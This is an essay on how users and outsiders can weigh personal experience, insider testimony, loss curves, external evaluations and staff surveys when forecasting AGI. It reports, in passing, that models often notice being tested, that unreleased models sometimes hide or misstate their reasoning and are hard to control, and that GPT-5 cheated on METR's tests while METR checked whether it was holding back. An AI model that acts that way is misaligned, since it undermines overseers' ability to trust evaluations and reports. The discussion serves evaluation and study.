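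People who learned by clicking typically clicked only about 15 times in total, and the latest results influenced them most. With so few clicks, many people see a rare result less often than its probability would suggest, or never. For example, a result with a 10 per cent chance on each click will fail to appear in seven clicks almost half the time. People who read about a rare result, by contrast, tend to treat it as more likely than it is.

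If an agent ruins someone's files once in every 200 sessions, more than three-quarters of users will never have seen it happen after 50 sessions, and they may think the warnings are overblown. Someone who has only read Piper's story may be too worried to try an agent at all. Rare successes could likewise impress readers more than users. However, a heavy user has far more than 15 sessions to learn from, which removes much of the error. And people who read about AI usually get a story, with no indication of how often such things happen.

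Asking users to explain their judgements can make those judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from best to nearly worst. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating the jams. Wilson and Schooler think people write down whatever reasons are easiest to put into words and then change their opinion to fit.

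A user who senses that a new model has better judgement might, when asked why, mention its speed or how many lines of code it wrote, because those are easy to describe. A critic can then correctly point out that lines of code prove very little. This wouldn't change the user's mind, because the number of lines was never what had convinced them.

People still need to give reasons for their views. Wilson and Schooler had an expert ranking for comparison, so they could tell that explaining made the ratings worse, but no such standard exists for forecasts of AGI. Describing particular cases, as the nurses in Kahneman and Klein's paper did, is probably safer than explaining a general impression.

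### "You have not used it enough"

Shumer said that people who thought AI had stopped improving hadn't used the current models, had an incentive to play down what was happening, or were remembering an experience from 2024. He was right that AI was still improving. But people can just as easily say the same things to someone who uses the latest models every day, has nothing to gain from doubting them, and still thinks that most lawyers will keep their jobs.

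He also told readers what to do if AI failed at a task: rephrase the request, give it more context and try again. This is good advice for learning to use a tool, but as an argument it can go on indefinitely, because after ten failures an eleventh attempt might still work. A listener who is told "You have not used it enough" doesn't learn which model did what, or how often, so they have no evidence to examine and can only defer to the speaker or go away and practise.

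The accusation is sometimes true. For example, it would have been true of the developers in He and colleagues' study during their first months with AI. To make it testable, an enthusiast would have to say in advance how much practice is enough and what result would count against them. They might say, "Spend 40 hours using the best agent for your own work, then give it ten typical jobs. If it can't do at least five, I'm wrong."

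Reports of failure, like reports of success, are hard to check when they leave out details. One software engineer quoted by Mediaite accused the essay's author of lying and wrote that AI "can't do any of what's described here", but he didn't name a model or a task. Even when an agent succeeds in front of a sceptic, the sceptic can always say that the task was too easy or the demonstration was staged, just as an enthusiast can always respond to a failure by asking for another attempt. Publishing the whole session would at least let both of them examine what happened.

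Often one side is arguing about whether an agent can do a job, and the other about whether it does the job reliably. One good session is enough to refute the engineer's "can't", but it is far too little evidence for "usually perfect". Piper's deleted files are compatible with both an agent that usually works and one that rarely does.

Willison recommends an account that avoids some of these problems. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, described in detail how he tried them on increasingly ambitious projects, from simple programs for collecting information about YouTube videos to rewriting scikit-learn, a major machine-learning library, in another programming language. Readers can examine the projects, and they can't accuse him of wishful thinking because he started as a sceptic. But Willison describes the post as one of a genre in which people conceded that agents had become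 good in November 2025. Sceptics who tried agents that winter and remained sceptical had less reason to write about it, so the genre probably makes conversion look more common than it was.

Even a detailed example proves little if the speaker could choose which one to show. If an agent succeeds at a certain kind of job only 5 per cent of the time, an enthusiast who gives it 60 jobs still has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one success to post online. A sceptic has the same chance of getting at least one failure from 60 jobs given to an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A post showing a single success is therefore almost equally likely whether the agent is terrible or excellent, and a reader who knows this should hardly change their mind. When thousands of people try the same model, striking examples of both kinds are practically certain to appear.

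A single success can be decisive when the listener thought that AI couldn't do something even once. If a model proves a famous open conjecture, that shows AI can find such a proof, however many other attempts failed. But by February 2026, when Shumer described his app, most well-informed people already accepted that an agent could sometimes build an app on its own. They doubted that the result was usually perfect, and to persuade them he would have had to say how many apps he had asked for and how many worked.

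## How far should an outsider move on an insider's word?

Most people who hear a striking claim about an AI model can't look at the logs, and if the model is unreleased, they can't try it either. Ben, the editor who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, might hear a researcher at an AI company say AGI will almost certainly arrive by then, and a computer science professor say the idea is absurd. He doesn't have ten years to learn the subject, so he has to decide which of them to believe.

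In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) compared someone in this position to a juror who didn't see the crime and has no opinion of her own about who did it, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each of them sees. He listed five sources of evidence a novice could use to judge people who claim expert knowledge: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate their expertise, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

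An AI company employee can be an eyewitness and a claimed expert in the same conversation. If she says an unreleased model finished a certain job last week, an outsider mainly needs to know whether she saw it. But her prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 could be wrong even if she has seen all the available evidence.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Ben will find the arguments hard to use directly. Many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true, and often can't tell whether they support the conclusion. But Ben can learn something from how the debate goes. If the researcher answers each of the professor's objections and he never answers hers, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, fluent replies, since a coached witness can give those too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!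 Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects a well-prepared speaker to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

Third parties rate experts by giving them degrees and jobs. A company that pays someone to train frontier models has judged that she is good at training them. That judgment is a reason to trust her when she explains why a model improved, but a much weaker reason to trust her when she predicts what AI will do to the world, because she wasn't hired to make such predictions.

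Novices can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about anything else. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the colleagues who back up a claim have the same bias. For instance, a research community might routinely exaggerate its results to outsiders to attract funding. The professor may have interests too, such as a reputation built on scepticism.

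Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Novices can use them to judge experts because a question that is too hard for novices now can be easy for them later. For example, only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to check on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge. Nobody has a record like this for AGI, so Ben has to rely on shorter-term forecasts, on which company leaders have been slightly too optimistic and most other groups too cautious.

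### When does a second witness add anything?

Goldman thinks Ben would often go wrong by just counting how many experts are on each side, though this makes agreement look like the simplest of the five to use. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to believe him than his own word did. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible after a fourth person repeats it uncritically.

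He proves the point with probabilities. Suppose one expert says that AGI is close and a second agrees. Ben should ask how likely the second was to agree if the first is right, and how likely if she is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the agreement gives him no further evidence. This is true even if the second expert would agree with her only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong.

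An extra witness adds evidence if he might have caught the first one's mistake, for example because he ran his own experiment, or because he looked hard for flaws in her reasons and found none. So colleagues who talk to each other all day can still strengthen each other's testimony if they challenge each other's reasoning.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

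Anna used the same rule to weigh her own year of sessions, but Ben has to apply it to an insider's statement that she is convinced. He needs to estimate how much more often insiders say this when AGI is coming than when it isn't.

Suppose a certain kind of researcher has a 0.8 probability of saying she is convinced if AGI is coming before 2030, and a 0.5 probability if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. Ben's 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4 divided by 1.4, or about 29 per cent. The table gives the results for other kinds of testimony, including that of a salesperson who would say the same thing almost regardless of whether AGI is coming by then.

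| What Ben hears | Likelihood ratio | Ben's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher is convinced | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 29% |
| One salesperson is convinced | 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14 | 22% |
| One researcher is not convinced | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 9% |
| Ten researchers judge independently and all are convinced | 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110 | 96% |
| Ten researchers repeat one judgement | 1.6 | 29% |
| Ten researchers judge independently: seven are convinced and three are not | 1.6⁷ × 0.4³ ≈ 1.7 | 30% |

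A researcher who doubts that AGI is close changes Ben's estimate more than one who is convinced, because she would rarely doubt it if it were true. The senior employee's shift towards longer timelines in 2025 was therefore valuable evidence.

Ben also needs to know about people who haven't spoken. If he hears only from the seven convinced researchers and thinks they are the whole group, he will raise his estimate to 87 per cent. Hearing from the other three would bring it back down to 30.

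Past false alarms give some idea of how often insiders are convinced that AGI is close when it isn't, though the rate is hard to estimate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join these companies, which makes conviction common there whether or not it is correct. Ben probably knew that many insiders expect AGI soon when he settled on 20 per cent. If so, he has already counted most of this evidence, and hearing the same thing from one more insider should hardly move him.

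### Can followers be evidence?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that witnesses who don't judge independently can still add evidence. He says Goldman's proof to the contrary depends on an unjustified assumption and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side.

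We can easily invent a case in which someone who merely repeats a view adds something. Suppose half of the researchers in the table are careful and half are boosters. If AGI is coming before 2030, both groups say they are convinced 80 per cent of the time. If it isn't, the careful ones say they are convinced 20 per cent of the time and the boosters 80 per cent, which averages to the 50 per cent in the example. Ben doesn't know which group the researcher he heard belongs to, so he moves his estimate to 29 per cent.

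Then one of her colleagues repeats her view. He hasn't studied the question, but he has worked beside her for years and only repeats people he has found to be careful. Ben now knows that she is careful, so the likelihood ratio becomes 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, and his probability rises to 50 per cent. Goldman could reply that the colleague isn't a blind follower, since he was more likely to repeat her view if it was true. In effect, the colleague is rating her expertise, which is another of the five sources. Either way, Ben should ask how people chose whom to repeat before he dismisses them for repeating a view.

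Levy doubts that outsiders can tell whether the members of a field rely on each other too much, because judging this requires knowing the field well. Scientists constantly rely on each other, and a biologist, for example, accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. People who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a novice can't easily see why that accusation is unfair while a similar one about another field might be fair. Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria help people extend their existing trust to new sources, but are little use to someone who has no idea whom to trust.

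If Levy is right, Ben can't work out how independent a group of AI researchers is, but he doesn't need an exact figure. If he thinks the ratio for a convinced insider is between 1.1 and 1.6, he ends up between 22 and 29 per cent, and few of his decisions will depend on where in that range he is. The number of independent witnesses matters much more, because wrongly treating ten people as independent takes him from 29 to 96 per cent.

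### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The blogger paddo counted 169 million views for the first post within five days (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views.

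Coxon's warning of a catastrophe implies a timeline, since AI would presumably have to become extremely capable before it could kill everyone. He also wrote that these would "soon be superhuman systems".

News outlets differed on how much experience Coxon had. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* stresses that he had been at Anthropic for just four months. Coxon had written of three years of research across OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports this correctly, but its Fortune headline gives him three years at "the lab". paddo cites a report that he joined Anthropic in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definitive conclusion after "six weeks on the job".

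How far an outsider should move depends on the claim. Coxon worked on pretraining, so in three years he had plenty of opportunity to see how fast models were improving and to hear what colleagues at two companies thought. But his opinion of how Anthropic behaves rests on a few months there.

He had less financial reason to exaggerate than most insiders. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their stock vests, and he left after four. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks that giving up the stock protects him from the charge of profiting from the industry he criticises. But the researcher told Axios that he still owns equity in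 OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic stock makes it much less likely that he was lying, though he could still be mistaken.

### What Coxon saw, concluded and feared

Coxon said he had heard executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He told Axios that models often realise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Ben has good reason to accept these reports, because Coxon was in a position to observe what he described. The last is especially credible because it weakens Coxon's case.

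His claim that neither company was acting responsibly is a conclusion that someone else could reject after seeing everything he saw. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under.

Coxon's prediction of superhuman systems is also a conclusion, and he supported it with public evidence. Huamani quotes him as writing that "we have all witnessed the progress" in areas such as hacking, and that it was not slowing. If everyone has seen this progress, Ben can assess it for himself. Coxon's word adds something only if three years of training models made him better at judging where the progress is heading, or if he was also relying on something he didn't mention.

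Finally, he feared that AI might kill everyone and that companies under pressure to race would cut corners in future. He wasn't predicting either. Ben should take these fears seriously when deciding what precautions to support, but they give him little reason to change his estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The fact that someone resigned with a warning should barely change Ben's estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable exits or mass statements over safety at frontier companies since 2023. Suppose these companies have 5,000 employees, each with a one in 1,000 chance of publicly resigning in this way in a given year even if AGI is decades off. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is then over 99 per cent.

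### What his colleagues added

The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic were less predictable. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people want. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A few days later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

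According to paddo, this turned a resignation into a disclosure. That is true of one of Coxon's claims, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Each of these colleagues was reporting his own belief, and each had reason to think his employer might not like him doing so. Together, their statements leave little doubt that the belief is common at Anthropic.

They add much less to the case that the belief is true. They work at one company, use the same models and have heard the same arguments, so they are closer to the table's ten researchers who repeat one judgement than to its ten independent ones. However, Hubinger and Marks study alignment for a living and Coxon did not. They may well have looked for flaws in the argument themselves, which by Goldman's test would make their agreement some evidence for the belief.

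Hubinger's figure is weak evidence about timelines. To give AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, Hubinger has to think there is at least a 10 per cent chance of AI that could do so by then. Ben already gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. Hubinger probably expects powerful AI much sooner than Ben does, but Ben can't work that out from this number.

It is also unclear whether Hubinger's figure comes from anything he saw at work. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom would have had no access to frontier companies' unreleased models. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and the survey set no deadline, so he is more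 worried than the typical respondent, but a person could arrive at his figure through argument alone. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a July petition asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300. An outsider should not repeat the update from Ben's word for each signature, because everyone signed the same text and many probably signed because colleagues did. The petition also made no forecast, so someone who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance before 2030 could sign it.

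### The critics' replies

Many critics complained that Coxon had given no details. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not revealing non-public information". The lack of detail is a good reason for Ben not to move far. People listened to Coxon because of his access, but apart from what colleagues said in private, he told them little they couldn't have learned without it. Forlini also objected that Coxon didn't tell the public what to do, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

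In *The contagion of fear*, the engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) called Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon had probably caught his fear from someone else and was passing it on. Cantrill worried that people then treat the number of frightened experts as a kind of evidence, which drowns out contrary voices. When he was a student, he and some friends played a prank in which they told a room full of people that a computer virus was spreading through their machines. Some of those people went on believing it after the friends confessed.

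Cantrill's objection works best against the fear of extinction. Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, and Cantrill is right that Coxon is an expert on neither. The objection is weaker against what Coxon had seen for himself. Cantrill doubts the danger because AI can act in the physical world only as far as people let it, and because robots are nowhere near able to take over. This may be a good reply to the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but it is weak evidence against AGI arriving early, because AGI only has to do cognitive work.

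Newport thinks Hubinger was probably talking about a narrow kind of agent that runs unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He says the companies could stop building these agents, and suspects they carry on because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If many insiders share such a belief, they would sound convinced whether or not AGI was close, so Ben should lower his ratio. But Hubinger had written about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so Newport's advice about today's agents doesn't address what he wrote.

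Newport says that agents based on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies suggest. Ben should test this claim as he tests Coxon's. Newport has no formal ties to Silicon Valley, which removes one source of bias but also means he hasn't seen the unreleased models. Newport also says that many computer scientists outside the industry agree with him, but Ben has to ask how many of them reached that opinion independently.

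The 169 million views are no evidence for or against Coxon, though some people took the size of the audience as a sign that this warning was different. Lichtenberg explains that in an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed something and sensibly follow them instead of relying on their own judgement, so the view of a huge majority can rest on a few early opinions. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

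Ben learned that fear of AI is common among senior people at Anthropic, which he may have partly known already, and that one researcher felt strongly enough to give up a lot of money. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems reasonable for the whole episode, which would raise his estimate from 20 to 23 per cent.

### Axios's report on unreleased models

Eleven weeks later, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on many more people, all unnamed. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely.

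The sources were not independent, and they didn't all say that AGI was coming before 2030. Treating them as 24 independent researchers of the kind in the table, all convinced that it was, would raise Ben's probability to more than 99.99 per cent, which is absurd. Mills doesn't say how many worked at each company or how many had used the models themselves, and someone "familiar with the internal debates" may have heard about a model from a colleague. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so Ben may be hearing from the seven and not the three.

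Still, the sources came from two rival companies with different models. If staff at each company noticed the same thing separately, their reports are better evidence than reports from any number of people at one company. Two independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would take Ben from 20 to 39 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because people move between the companies, as Coxon did, and read the same arguments online.

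Some of the sources' claims were observations. They said that the new models were hard to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Shock is more informative than enthusiasm because it means the results exceeded the expectations of people who already expected a lot. It would be more informative still if Ben knew which results shocked the researchers and what they had predicted.

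Ben can't check these sources' records, jobs or interests, as Goldman would want him to, so he has to trust Mills to have done it. But he can ask what the companies would like him to believe. They benefit if customers and investors think their next models are far more powerful, so he should be a little wary of that claim. It is less obvious that they benefit if people think they can't control those models. Some critics think they do, and Axios describes the suspicion that such warnings raise valuations and invite regulation that would protect the biggest companies. However, the sources also accused executives of being out of touch with the severity of the risks, which would be odd if the aim were to promote the companies.

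Neither company denied the report. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

Ben doesn't need anonymous sources for everything in the report. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved for more than 150 years, and mathematicians outside Anthropic can check the proof. This is like Goldman's eclipse. In the summer, an outsider could only take an insider's word that unreleased models were much better at mathematics, but by November there was a public result. The proof supports what the sources said about the models' power, at least in mathematics, and gives Ben some reason to trust them on things he can't check. It doesn't confirm that the models are hard to control, although the companies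 have separately acknowledged several safety incidents with models they were testing.

The sources disagreed once they began to draw conclusions. Some thought researchers could fix the control problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. If people with similar access disagree this much, the access doesn't settle the question, and Ben has no reason to adopt the gloomier view just because the people who hold it have seen the models. On AGI itself, Mills writes that internal models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a higher standard than AGI, so readers can't tell from it how close the models are to matching people.

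The most frightening statements were about the future. One researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter until they are "actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people. Ben could fully accept this conditional claim without believing that such models will exist by 2030. Other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They may know their executives well enough to judge, and a regulator should want to hear from them, but Ben learns nothing from these fears about when AGI will arrive.

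In September, Axios said it had been talking for months to dozens of people inside these companies. It conceded that their warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless not to take them seriously, because these people see models before the public does. Some of them were probably also among the two dozen people in the November report. If Ben had already raised his estimate because of the September warnings, he should count only what was new in the second report, such as the shock at recent results, and not the same people's alarm again.

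## How can private experience be turned into evidence others can check?

An AI company can make some of its staff's private evidence public by publishing the measurements they see. OpenAI did this on 22 November 2026, when it released its record of pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onwards. Its chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

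In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss, which measures prediction error, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct token) over a whole test text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

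GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code from OpenAI's own codebase, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), meaning it gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 per cent. When OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, the loss was about 0.76, a typical probability of 47 per cent. The company kept the code out of training, so the models couldn't have memorised it.

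OpenAI had tracked this kind of score privately since at least 2019. Its researchers could therefore see how good a new model was before reinforcement learning changed it, while outsiders could use only the finished product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An employee would have had good evidence for saying in late 2025 that pretraining had stalled, and for saying a few months later that it was working again.

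### What did the release settle?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. That ratio depends on how they fit the trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

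Outsiders now know that OpenAI's base models began improving much faster at predicting its code, but they don't know why this happened or how long the faster pace will last. Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at METR's new rate and around three years at the old one.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was mostly catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, the loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have discussed this explanation. It is plausible, and much of the evidence for it was already public. But explaining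 a sudden drop after seeing it is easier than predicting one, and OpenAI's staff had inside knowledge to rely on.

The result also depends on OpenAI's choice of test text. A company could lower the loss on its own code by training on more code of a similar kind, without making the model much better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by testing their abilities rather than by their loss on one fixed text, because they had trained the models on different data. In small training runs, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

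OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change it made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some real progress in the flat part of the curve. It wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

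Outsiders can't investigate these problems without the test text, and OpenAI can't publish it without revealing its code. An independent organisation could instead keep its own secret text and test every company's models on it, measuring loss per character so that models that split text into tokens differently could be compared.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out what models learn in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Conversely, METR found no sudden change in two capability indices, including Epoch's, to match the drop in loss. Its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which would affect benchmark scores but not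 loss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models does not show up in their loss. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Measuring loss on web text instead of code gave a similar result, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's choice of code, though the result may not apply to OpenAI's models.

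Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. Each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the two sets of scores directly. Still, an OpenAI employee who felt in 2025 that pretraining had stopped working would have been wrong to assume that it had stopped working at every company.

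The loss data can correct a vague impression of how fast pretraining is improving, but they can't show when AGI will arrive. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's staff had the loss curve for years but still had to try the models to find out what they could do.

### Letting outsiders see the evidence

A company can let outsiders examine evidence that it won't publish. When METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic provided data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power; benchmark scores for unreleased models; forecasts for a future model; and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this list.

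The arrangement let METR share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

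Outsiders can dispute the part that METR did publish. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so perhaps they didn't cause Anthropic's either. This is a good challenge that uses only public data. But if the redacted evidence rules out this explanation, METR may not be free to say how.

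Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's results surprising. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that insiders had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew implied short timelines. But insiders had sometimes sounded convinced and been wrong, so outsiders had good reason to discount their warnings. METR's staff had seen the data, didn't work for Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so their report deserved a bigger response than another warning from an insider.

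Companies also let outsiders test finished models before release, as OpenAI did with METR and GPT-5 in 2025. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that it is holding back, and a high score may mean that it cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

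This kind of access is a good way to check claims like "our next model is far better at programming". It is less useful for claims about the model after that, because the tester sees what one model can do but not how hard it was to build. The tester also has to trust the company's answers. If the company releases the model a few weeks later, outsiders can run many of the same tests then, so the main benefit of this access is getting results sooner.

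### Surveys of company staff

Staff surveys can collect the impressions of many insiders without revealing secrets. Anthropic has included them in its system cards, its published reports on model testing. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the card for Mythos, a later and more powerful model, reported a Slack poll of 130 people.

These surveys ask staff how much more productive AI makes them. In one, the median answer among heavy users of the model was two times, and the mean was over three. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers, which affect the mean a lot in a group this small. If one of 18 people changed their answer from two to 20, the mean would rise by one and the median probably wouldn't move.

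The question can also mean two things. Suppose an engineer has a job that would take 40 hours by hand, and AI cuts it to 20. She spends the other 20 hours building ten small tools that would have taken ten hours each without AI. She was twice as fast on the job she would have done anyway, but three and a half times as fast if we count everything, because she did 140 hours' work in 40. The second figure makes AI's contribution look larger than it is, since she would never have built most of the tools by hand. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff may be answering in this second way.

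Anthropic used its staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, along with unpublished research tests and monitoring, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the questions' wording and level of detail, and people's poor record of estimating how much AI helps them.

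METR advises companies to survey more people and to ask how much more value they produce with AI, rather than how much faster they work. It also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, because they are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI pays off. A manager can compare what a team delivered this quarter with last year's results, while a programmer mostly remembers individual sessions. But managers at an AI company may also be biased, because they own shares too and may have told their bosses that the AI tools were worth the money.

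Researchers can also check people's answers by attaching real consequences to them. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. It would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month, so they have a reason to answer carefully.

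METR also wants to survey the same people again. Its respondents thought AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. If they then report a fourfold gain, AI will probably have improved faster than they expected. They could still be wrong about both numbers, so repeated surveys work best alongside records of what people produced.

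### Publishing the whole session

A complete transcript keeps details that are lost when a survey reduces a year of experience to a number. After Willison tried GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, he published the exported transcript of a session in which he had it make a video. Readers can check how much help the model needed without relying on his memory, because they can see what he asked for and where he stepped in. For example, he told the model to make the video square and later to make it 20 seconds long.

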